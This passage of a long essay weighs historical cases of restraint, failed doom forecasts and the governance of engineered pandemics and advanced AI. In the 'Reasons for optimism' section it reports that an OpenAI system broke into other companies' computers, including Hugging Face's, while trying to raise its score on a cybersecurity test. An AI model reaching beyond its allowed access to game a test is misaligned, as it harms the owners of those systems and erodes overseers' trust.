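The world also had time to respond because the harm could not spread from the three children to anyone else. If a mirror bacterium escaped, there might be no such chance. Suppose 50 groups could eventually make one, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given decade. The chance that at least one would go ahead is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent. A rule that 98 per cent of scientists obey can work well for gene editing but fail completely for an organism that could cause a disaster by escaping once.

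### Restraint under temptation

The cases look different when we set the strength of the incentive beside the outcome:

| Technology | Feasible at the time? | Incentive to continue | Main reason for stopping | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiological weapons | Yes | Weak | Nuclear weapons were more useful | Yes |
| 10-gigaton bomb | Probably | Weak | No military need | Yes |
| Weather warfare | Doubtful | Moderate | Exposure and little proven effect | Yes |
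| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Strong | Danger | Seven months, then rules that soon loosened |
| American biological weapons | Yes | Moderate at most | Limited use, and fear that others would copy them | Yes |
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes | Strong | Did not stop | No |
| Mirror life | Not yet | Weak so far | Danger | Yes, for two years |
| Germline editing | Yes, but unsafe | Weak to moderate | Danger and ethical objections | Broken in 2018, then restored |

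People did not give up the technology for good in either of the two cases with a strong incentive. Scientists reasonably returned to recombinant DNA once the evidence reassured them, and the Soviet Union never stopped developing biological weapons. Eight cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and a different selection would look somewhat better. Some governments gave up nuclear weapons programmes despite real fears for their security, though often under pressure from an ally or after the threat had receded. In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind soldiers, which several countries had been developing, and armies have largely kept to the ban. But such lasers would have added little to what armies could already do. When there is a strong military or commercial incentive to pursue a technology, societies rarely seem to give it up for good mainly because of its danger.

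People have given up technologies much more successfully before many of them had a stake in continuing. Maas notes that past restraint was easier when development was long and uncertain, offered no profitable products along the way and depended on a single institution, or when the public disliked the idea. He thinks fewer of these conditions hold for AI. Developing mirror life is long and uncertain, but it does offer profitable products along the way. Patients already take etelcalcetide, a drug made almost entirely from right-handed amino acids, and companies that sell such drugs will want cheaper ways to make them. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a future drug company that promises to build mirror life safely and asks everyone to trust it.

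## Do failed predictions of doom discredit new warnings?

The scientists who warned about mirror life asked their colleagues to give up a goal because of a disaster that has never happened. A sceptic can answer that people have been predicting technological disasters for a century and civilisation has survived. Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, makes this argument in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026).

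### A century of expected catastrophes

Landau-Taylor finds almost no popular fear of this kind before 1914. Some nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. After the First World War, writers and politicians across the West suddenly expected new weapons to destroy civilisation. Later generations expected the same of radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted mines, pollution, global warming and now AI.

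Landau-Taylor thinks these fears follow a common course. Researchers describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then argue, on much weaker grounds, that it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, often without anyone having refuted the original argument. He objects mainly to inferring that a disaster is close because it is possible.

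The argument is strongest as a claim about how much evidence a popular alarm provides. If people enjoy stories of apocalypse, they will spread them whether or not the danger is real. Suppose alarms catch on for 90 per cent of real dangers and 60 per cent of imaginary ones. Someone who gave a danger a 2 per cent chance of being real should then raise that to only about 3 per cent when an alarm about it catches on. The scientific evidence for the danger is a separate matter, and Landau-Taylor agrees that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. He also accepts that the power to destroy has grown since 1918, the point Sagan made in reply to the charge of false alarm.

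### What people predicted and what happened

On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told the House of Commons that the bomber would always get through. He predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. By 1937 British officials expected bombing to kill 600,000 people in the first two months of a war. Bombs killed about 60,000 British civilians in the nearly six years of war that followed. Landau-Taylor puts the death toll of the whole war at around 7 per cent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as died in the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century, and Europe rebuilt after both.

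Baldwin was wrong about the next war, but his fear would have been reasonable a generation later, when the superpowers had thermonuclear missiles.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by claiming that "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. The Free Press's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong—but He Still Changed the World* quotes his forecasts of at least 100 million starvation deaths every year and a world population of about 1.5 billion by 1985.

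Instead, the death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, and the population grew from 3.5 billion to 8.3 billion. These figures come from a hostile obituary, Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), but the trend is not in dispute. Famines continued, but the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* counts fewer than 9 million famine deaths between 1970 and 2022, compared with about 130 million in the previous hundred years. The average yearly toll fell to about an eighth of its earlier level, although it has risen in the past few years.

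Ehrlich's defenders can't easily say that his warning prevented the famines, because he had written that they would come "in spite of any crash programs". Plant breeders had also been developing high-yielding wheat in Mexico since the 1940s, and farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting it when the book came out. A more sympathetic obituary, Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*, describes his warnings as overstated but plausible at the time. Fear of overpopulation also did harm. Ehrlich had endorsed compulsory population control if voluntary methods failed. In 1976–77 doctors in India sterilised about eight million people, many of them under coercion, and from around 1980 China limited most families to one child.

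In 1980 Ehrlich accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon, who thought that human ingenuity would overcome shortages. Ehrlich chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten), and the two men put a notional $200 on each. Simon would pay the difference if the total price, adjusted for inflation, rose between September 1980 and September 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if the total fell. After inflation, all five metals became cheaper. Copper, for example, fell by about 24 per cent, which added $48 to Ehrlich's bill. He sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

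Ehrlich might have won the bet in a different decade. Hannah Ritchie, in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), checked each metal separately in every decade since 1900 and found that each man would have won about half the time. Economists who priced the whole basket of metals over all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008 found that Ehrlich would have won 61 of them. Ritchie still sides with Simon, because prices have hardly changed in more than a century even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel. That is good evidence that these metals are not about to run out. But metal prices provide very little evidence about Ehrlich's main prediction, which was about food, and none about whether a new weapon could end civilisation.

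Sagan also made a forecast that failed. In January 1991, when Iraq was threatening to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, he warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells, and firefighters put out the last fire in November. The sky around the Persian Gulf was black at noon, and temperatures there fell by several degrees. But Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, atmospheric scientists who studied the smoke from aircraft, reported in 1992 that the fires had produced less smoke than expected, that it had stayed fairly low and soon left the air, and that its effect on the global climate was insignificant. Sagan listed the forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995) and admitted that he had not stressed the uncertainty enough.

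### Has nuclear winter failed too?

In Palladium, Landau-Taylor uses the Kuwaiti fires as evidence against nuclear winter, which Sagan had helped describe. According to the theory, the cold would last for years because soot from burning cities would reach the stratosphere, above the rain that could wash it out. Landau-Taylor adds that smoke from Canadian wildfires did reach the stratosphere in 2017 but dissipated much faster than the models predicted.

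Neither fire is a close test. The oil wells burned as hundreds of separate flames, but the theory depends on large parts of a city burning together and driving up one huge column of hot air. The Canadian fires support part of the theory, because sunlight warmed the dark particles and lifted the smoke well above the height it had reached from the fires alone. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, cites satellite measurements of this effect. Pengfei Yu and colleagues found in 2019 that the smoke climbed from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. They also found that it disappeared about 40 per cent sooner than a standard model would have predicted, because sunlight broke down its organic part, so Landau-Taylor has a point about the models. A burning city would produce a different mixture of soot and organic smoke, in proportions that scientists can't yet predict well.

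The most thorough recent review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), neither confirmed nor dismissed the theory. Its committee, which did no modelling itself, found large uncertainties at nearly every stage, from how much of a modern city would burn to how quickly rain would remove the soot. It concluded that together these prevent precise estimates for any particular war. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of warheads, far more than countries could now use, so the committee proposed that modellers study a war using 2,000 (National Academies). Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided.

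Landau-Taylor is therefore right that nobody has established the theory of nuclear winter, but it doesn't belong on a list of failed prophecies. Sagan and his colleagues predicted what would follow a large nuclear war. No such war has happened, so the years of peace since 1983 aren't evidence against their prediction.

### Warnings that people acted on

A prediction can also fail because people believed it. Scientists warned about CFCs in 1974, governments later cut them, and most of the ozone layer survived. Someone who counted only the disasters that happened would class that warning as a false alarm. Landau-Taylor credits "the normal operation of industry" with solving pollution, but he also writes that most wealthy countries made companies install the filters and treatment plants. Those countries passed the laws in response to warnings.

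The effect of warnings about the Year 2000 computer problem is much harder to judge. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 00 as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 0 and get −65 instead of 35. By the 1990s computers ran payrolls, power stations and air traffic control, and some people expected widespread collapse. Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank's American securities business, put the chance of a severe world recession at 70 per cent. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong.

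Many engineers think the repairs prevented serious failures. Testers found real faults, and some they missed did harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Sceptics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, reply that countries and small firms that had done little got through the date about as easily as those that had spent heavily. Italy and Russia, for instance, had spent far less than Britain or the United States.

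That comparison doesn't settle the matter, because Italian companies used many of the same programs that American suppliers had already corrected, Russia depended less on computers, and a small firm could fix a fault after it appeared. The programmers were right that software would mishandle the date, though the sceptics are probably right that much of the money went on systems where waiting would have been cheaper. Nobody knows whether economies would have collapsed without the repairs, so a historian could reasonably include the Year 2000 problem in a list of false alarms or leave it out.

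### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner made a careful attempt at such a tally in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases of governments supposedly regulating something harmless. They found 88 alleged cases, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. They relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national reviews, and on individual studies only where there was no review.

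| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
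| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The swine flu case began when a new virus infected a dozen soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918–19, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when doctors linked it to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal disease of the nerves. The government stopped the programme, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner think Ford's decision was defensible, given what scientists knew. But one adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, which would have spared people the side effects of an unnecessary injection. Officials rejected this proposal because they feared that distribution would take too long.

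The other three genuine false alarms concerned saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Four cases out of 88 is less than 5 per cent, but that does not mean only 5 per cent of warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner judged the risk either real or absent in 32 cases, and 4 of those alarms, or 12.5 per cent, were false. They left out the MMR scare, which was plainly a false warning, because no regulator had acted on it. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the share would be 15 out of 43, or 35 per cent. If the 32 disputed risks also did not exist, it would be 47 out of 75, or 63 per cent. But some alarms in these groups were sound. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device on the list of unregulated alarms, injured many women.

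*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticised an earlier version of the review for calling risks real when nobody had demonstrated harm. Cox said, for example, that it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. The list of cases gives this criticism some support, since it counts monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe, as a real risk. On the other hand, Hansen and Tickner began with cases that critics had called false alarms, so their list should contain more false alarms than a random sample would. Most of the cases concern food, medicines and chemicals, so although they help show whether regulators overreact, they are weak evidence about warnings of global catastrophe.

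### The argument from coffee

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, compared the fear that AI will destroy humanity to old fears about coffee. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander examined what such a comparison could prove. The coffee example shows only that false alarms happen, which was already known. People have also worried too little about some dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Alexander argued that a general rule would require showing that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubted that anyone had done so or could. One example would be slight evidence if it came from a random sample of warnings, but people who cite coffee have usually chosen it because it supports their argument.

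Alexander admitted that people on his own side do the same. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power less than a day before Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good warning to anyone who is certain that something is impossible, but it doesn't show that any other invention is possible, because experts have also rightly dismissed perpetual motion machines.

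A pseudonymous blogger, algon33, went further in *The Doomers Were Right* (2025) and argued that many of the old fears had come true. Coffee houses did help revolutionaries to meet, machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people memorise less. The blogger thinks the benefits were worth it, but notes that earlier generations might not have agreed. Readers objected that these examples were also selected, from a much larger number of failed predictions. What happened also fell far short of what people feared. A prediction that coffee houses would destroy society was still wrong, even though a few conspirators met in them.

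### If 50 warnings were false

Suppose somebody did collect 50 comparable warnings of catastrophe and found that every one was false. Under Laplace's rule, the same rule used to estimate the next year's risk of nuclear war from 81 years without one, the chance that the next warning is true would be 1 in 52, or about 2 per cent. The Jeffreys prior would halve that to about 1 per cent. Either figure would justify ignoring most warnings about minor problems, but a 2 per cent chance that everyone will die is very high. If ten more warnings of the same kind followed, the chance under Laplace's rule that at least one was true would be 10/61, or about 16 per cent.

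Fifty failed warnings are good evidence that such warnings are rarely true, but poor evidence that they never are. If 1 in 20 were true, the chance of 50 false ones in a row would be about 8 per cent. If 1 in 100 were true, the chance would be 61 per cent. Anyone alive to check past warnings of human extinction will necessarily find that all of them failed.

The rule also assumes that the 50 warnings are independent, but real warnings often share authors and ideas. Ehrlich warned of both famine and nuclear winter, and many people who expected industry to poison the world later expected it to overheat the planet. If the 50 warnings were really ten versions each of five ideas, it would be fairer to count five failures. The rule would then give the next idea a 1 in 7 chance of being right.

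### Which warnings are comparable?

All of this arithmetic depends on which past warnings count as comparable. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to turn out a certain way, and almost any warning belongs to several. The warning about mirror bacteria belongs with other predictions that a technology could devastate the living world, which have a long record of failure. It also resembles the warning about CFCs, since in both cases scientists worked out how the harm would happen before anyone had observed it, and the CFC warning was right. But the early fears about recombinant DNA are similar too, because they also concerned organisms escaping from a laboratory, and those fears turned out to be exaggerated.

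Suppose that, of 20 past warnings in which scientists had described a detailed mechanism, ten proved true. Laplace's rule adds one to the number that were true and two to the total, giving the next such warning a chance of 11/22, or 50 per cent. The same warning about mirror life would then have a 2 per cent chance of being right if counted in one class and a 50 per cent chance if counted in the other. Changing the starting assumption from Laplace's to Jeffreys's moved the 2 per cent figure by only one percentage point, so the choice of class matters far more than the choice of formula.

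A broad class of past warnings offers more cases than a narrow one, but they may have little in common with the new warning. The class's record also depends on how bad an outcome has to be to count. In September 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill tens of millions of people. Covid-19 appeared within months, and the World Health Organization later estimated that it had led to about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. The warning was very nearly right, but it belongs in the record only if global disasters short of the end of civilisation count.

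Whether a warning has failed also depends on what its author claimed. If someone said that a catastrophe had a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, thirty years without one are strong evidence against the claim, because the chance of avoiding it for that long would have been only 4 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, that chance would have been 74 per cent, so the same thirty years are hardly any evidence against the claim. In Palladium, Landau-Taylor fairly complains that careful experts avoid giving dates and so are never publicly wrong. If experts stated a yearly probability, other people could at least check their forecasts as a group, even though no single decade without a catastrophe would prove a low figure wrong.

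### What a fair test would require

For a fair test, researchers could draw a random sample of warnings from the journals and newspapers of, say, 1900 to 1990. Before checking how the warnings turned out, they would record what each author expected, by when and with what probability, and what evidence the author gave. They would also sort the warnings into classes at this stage, so that knowing the results could not influence the sorting. Dangers that people reduced after hearing the warning would need their own category, with estimates of what would have happened otherwise. Those estimates would sometimes be little better than guesses, as the Year 2000 problem shows.

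The researchers should sample reassurances as well. Kehoe's assurances about leaded petrol were wrong, for example, and so was Admiral Leahy's confidence that the atomic bomb would fail. If experts who say something is safe are wrong about as often as those who say it is dangerous, a list of failed alarms is no reason to trust the reassurances more.

Even a very good test would mostly measure how reliably people predict harms that leave survivors. For a single warning about something worse, checking the steps of the argument is usually more informative than looking for similar warnings. For instance, the National Academies committee wants researchers to study nuclear winter by measuring what urban fires emit and simulating the same hypothetical wars with several independent models. If those models agreed that rain would remove most of the soot before it reached the stratosphere, that would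 be a better reason to stop worrying about nuclear winter than the fact that people had worried about it for a long time.

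## What separates the solved problems from the unsolved, and where do new threats fall?

People may act on a correct warning quickly, slowly or not at all. The histories of ozone, nuclear weapons, leaded petrol, carbon dioxide and biological weapons suggest seven features that could affect whether and how quickly they act. It helps if people see harm before a catastrophe, can survive the first failure and learn from it, and have enough time to respond. Control is probably easier if there are few producers or a scarce input, if an affordable substitute exists, and if outsiders can check who is complying. People also have more reason to act when they bear the consequences of the harm they cause.

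The table below gives a reason for each entry that people could reasonably dispute.

| | Ozone | Nuclear weapons | Leaded petrol | Carbon dioxide | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm before catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Partly: workers died early on, but the damage to the public was hard to see | Yes | Partly: Soviet officials hid the cause of the 1979 deaths |
| Survivable first failure | Yes | Partly: humanity survived two bombs, but might not recover from a full-scale war | Yes | Partly: warming is gradual but very slow to reverse | Partly: anthrax rarely spreads between people, but other germs do |
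| Few producers or a scarce input | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Affordable substitute | Yes | Partly: a strong ally can protect a country without the bomb | Yes | Partly: cheap for electricity, but not yet for some other uses | Partly: nuclear weapons can deter attack, but few countries have them |
| Compliance that can be checked | Yes | Partly: inspectors can count missiles but may miss a secret plant | Yes | Mostly: fuel sales reveal most emissions, but not those from forests | No |
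| Costs fall on those who cause them | Partly: the United States gained by acting alone, but CFC makers did not | Partly: an attacker risks retaliation, but neutral countries would suffer too | Partly: countries poisoned their own people, but the makers did not pay | No | Partly: an epidemic could return to the country that started it |
| Enough time | Yes, but only because chlorine does less damage than bromine | So far | Yes, but millions suffered first | Partly: too late to prevent serious damage, but not to limit it | So far |
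| Position in 2026 | Nearly solved | No use in war since 1945, but no cap on the two largest arsenals | Solved for road vehicles | Unsolved | Banned, but without inspectors |

### What the successes had in common

Ozone and leaded petrol are the problems closest to a full solution, and both had few producers, affordable substitutes and rules that outsiders could check. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on international coordination of efforts to cool the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere, credits much of the Montreal Protocol's success to having countries report how much of each ozone-depleting chemical they produce and consume. A rule based on the thickness of the ozone layer would have been much harder to enforce, because thickness also depends on the weather and on what every other country does. The paper adds that even hostile states accepted limits on nuclear weapons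 when they could check on each other through satellites, inspections and exchanges of data.

Good measurements are not enough to solve a problem, because they make an agreement easier to enforce but don't give anyone a reason to sign one. For example, governments know fairly accurately how far they are from their carbon dioxide targets, because they can work out most fossil emissions from fuel sales.

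A substitute is not enough either. Midgley had experimented with alcohol before leaded petrol went on sale, yet Americans burned leaded petrol for half a century. With CFCs, it helped that their manufacturers could also sell the replacements. Substitutes also made it easier to bring in poorer countries. According to Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), rich countries gained so much from ending CFC production that they could afford to pay poorer ones not to start it. The likely victims of climate change are relatively poor and can't pay wealthy emitters to stop.

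The table leaves out how much people want the dangerous technology. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in a study for the think tank CNAS, examined past attempts to ban or limit weapons. They concluded that success depends on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible people find it, and on whether social and political conditions make control feasible. This fits the history of biological weapons, which the United States gave up when it had little use for them and the Soviet Union secretly kept. The study also explains why weapons are harder to inspect than factories. Openness that reassures a rival can reveal a country's military weaknesses, whereas a chemical company that reports its output doesn't make its country easier to attack.

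### Why five cases cannot prove a cause

The feature that seems to separate solved problems from unsolved ones depends on how we classify nuclear weapons. If 81 years without nuclear war count as a success, then the solved problems are exactly those with few producers or a scarce input. Ozone, leaded petrol and nuclear weapons had this feature, and carbon dioxide and biological weapons did not. If the 12,000 remaining warheads count as a failure, this feature no longer fits the results, but four others fit equally well: a survivable first failure, an affordable substitute, compliance that can be checked and enough time. For each of these, only ozone and leaded petrol have a "yes" in the table, so we can't tell from it which of the four mattered.

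With seven features and only five cases, a perfect match could easily be an accident. Suppose someone filled in the table by tossing a coin for each entry. Any given feature would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five outcomes, but the chance that at least one of the seven would match is about 20 per cent. For someone who had tried out twenty features, it would be about 47 per cent. Hindsight makes this worse, because anyone who fills in the table already knows the outcomes. They might, for example, decide that there was enough time to save the ozone layer simply because it was saved.

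Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* shows how misleading a list of similarities can be. The article lists seven things that ozone depletion and climate change have in common:

- Scientists established both dangers fairly recently.
- Both come from technologies that many countries use.
- The gases stay in the air for a very long time.
- No country can solve either problem alone.
- Rich countries caused most of the damage.
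- Future generations will probably face greater risks.
- The United States plays a central part in both.

Someone who knew only this list might have expected the two treaties to do about equally well.

Scholars disagree about why the Montreal Protocol worked. Sunstein gives most weight to what the United States expected to gain, but notes that Barrett places more emphasis on enforcement and on the risk that polluting industries would move to other countries. In a response that accompanied a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw objected that the comparison with climate change played down important differences, and he questioned whether cost-benefit analysis was reliable.

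Individuals may matter too, and no row of the table covers them. Nielsen admires the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the atomic bomb project once it was clear that Germany was not building a bomb. Rotblat later helped found the Pugwash conferences on nuclear safety, which Nielsen credits with helping to make the nuclear treaties possible. If he is right, a danger with the same seven features might have turned out worse without a few determined people.

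The seven features are therefore most useful as a list of things to check in a new threat:

| | Engineered pandemics | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm before catastrophe | Partly | Yes, on a small scale |
| Survivable first failure | Depends on the germ | Unknown |
| Few producers or a scarce input | Mostly no | Yes for training a model, no for running it |
| Affordable substitute | Partly | Partly |
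| Compliance that can be checked | Mostly no | Partly |
| Costs fall on those who cause them | Partly | Mostly no |
| Enough time | Unknown | Possibly very little |

### Engineered pandemics

Engineered pandemics share most of the difficulties of biological weapons, and people outside governments may also be able to cause them. Treaties bind states, but they don't bind a small group that wants to spread a disease. Nielsen gives the example of Aum, a Japanese cult that worked on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons when this was much harder than it is today. Its nerve gas injured thousands of people, but its germ attacks failed. The cult is good evidence that some organised groups want to kill on a huge scale, and that making a biological weapon work was difficult in the 1990s.

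Engineered germs are harder to restrict than nuclear bombs, because each bomb requires more scarce plutonium or enriched uranium, while a virus copies itself. The main obstacle is skill, and AI may reduce how much of it an attacker needs. Nielsen cites a 2023 study in which a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model, making it far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Companies that make DNA to order are the nearest thing to a scarce supplier, so screening their orders could help, but only while attackers need to buy from them.

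Researchers also cannot easily replace the dangerous knowledge with something safer. To make a virus useful in medicine, they have to learn what controls its spread, its side effects and its ability to evade the immune system. Nielsen points out that someone who can adjust these properties to help patients can usually adjust them to cause harm. A ban on making particular viruses would leave most of this knowledge available.

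Natural pandemics provide some warning of engineered ones. Governments got practice in tracking a disease and developing vaccines during Covid-19, though an engineered germ might spread or kill in ways that Covid-19 did not. Responding quickly matters a great deal. Suppose infections double every four days and officials notice a new disease when it has infected 1,000 people. If they take 40 days to organise a response, about a million people will have caught it by then, compared with about 32,000 if they take 20 days.

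Better defences could shorten that delay. Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs the biotechnology company Red Queen Bio, has suggested wearable devices that would detect a germ and produce countermeasures in real time, an idea Nielsen calls speculative. The blogger Noah Smith, introducing Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, sees a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses, and says nobody knows which precautions would be enough. His estimate is one person's judgement, but his point about precautions is hard to dispute, since nobody has tested any defence against such a virus.

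### Advanced AI

AI companies train a model on large numbers of specialised chips and then run copies of it for their customers. Hatz reviewed 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. Several of them suggest controlling these chips much as governments control uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that chips and uranium are alike in some ways. Both have civilian and military uses, both are very expensive to produce, inspectors can measure how much of each there is, and a few suppliers dominate production.

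*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how such controls might work. Governments would forbid training that used more than a set amount of computing power. They would move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Rival countries would check on each other.

The limit would become less effective as researchers found ways to train models with fewer chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, training it in the same time two years from now might take about 11,000 chips at the slower rate, or 28 at the faster one. Inspectors could probably find a data centre with 11,000 chips, but they could easily miss 28.

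Barnett writes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so it is much easier to stop people from training a dangerous model than to stop them from using it.

Existing AI models are a partial substitute for more powerful ones. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that people have barely begun to use today's models, and could keep finding uses for them even if companies built nothing stronger. Today's models would satisfy many customers, but not a company or government that wanted to be ahead of its rivals.

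A company that releases a dangerous AI model receives the income, while most of the risk falls on the rest of the world. According to 80,000 Hours, a company that holds back for a week gives its rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers, so none wants to slow down first. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Nielsen expects much of the harm from very powerful AI to be hard to trace to any one company, so preventing it is a matter of non-market safety, the kind that companies have little commercial reason to provide.

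There may also be very little time. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 25 years after the first bomb. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly with AI's help. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work) within a year. Cotra doesn't present this as a forecast, and trends like this can slow down. But even a much slower pace would leave less time than governments took to build the nuclear inspection system.

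### Reasons for optimism about AI

Governments still have a chance to control AI chips. Barnett reports that a few factories make nearly all the most advanced chips, and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. He thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold. Hatz cites a study of nuclear inspections which concluded that an AI treaty could become about as manageable to verify as nuclear treaties, if governments concentrated on chips and prepared the methods in advance. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks under the START treaties, letting each other's inspectors into nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

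Smaller accidents may give useful warning. In July 2026 an OpenAI system broke into other companies' computers, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, while trying to improve its score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause its training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies might have to slow development to give society time to prepare. Participants in ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* discussed why the breach had affected public opinion in a way that years of talk about extinction had not. Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development.

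A shock can also make governments consider ideas they would normally dismiss. Hatz notes that between 1944 and 1951 they seriously discussed placing all dangerous nuclear work under international control. They reached no agreement, but the discussion went much further than it could have before Hiroshima.

AI could also strengthen defence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that well-built AI systems will be among the best tools for protecting people from careless or malicious ones (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). This is plausible for dangers such as software faults, which a company can correct as soon as an AI system finds them. AI helps less where defence requires new buildings or laws. Nielsen nevertheless remains an optimist, because he thinks it arrogant to assume that a problem has no solution if nobody can see one yet.

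### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WPXI) says that no particular incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety has not improved enough by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

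The effect on the arrival of dangerous AI is probably much smaller. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Most of the work that leads to better models continues, because Anthropic is delaying one training run and not its other research.

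A rule that covers every new model would do more. Anthropic has also said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei has proposed for all companies would delay it by about four months. Lifland's estimate and theirs both come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they do not independently confirm each other.

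Anthropic's main reason for the delay, however, was to make the model safer and to protect its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. If six weeks of security work prevented a theft, it could do much more good than postponing dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

The delay meets the conditions that made recombinant DNA a good test of restraint. Anthropic was able to start the training and wanted the model, but waited because of the danger. However, only one company waited, and for six weeks, while every known laboratory kept to the recombinant DNA moratorium for seven months. The delay is also hard for outsiders to verify. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have reached a natural gap between models, and another replied that an employee would probably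 expose such a deception. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable ones.

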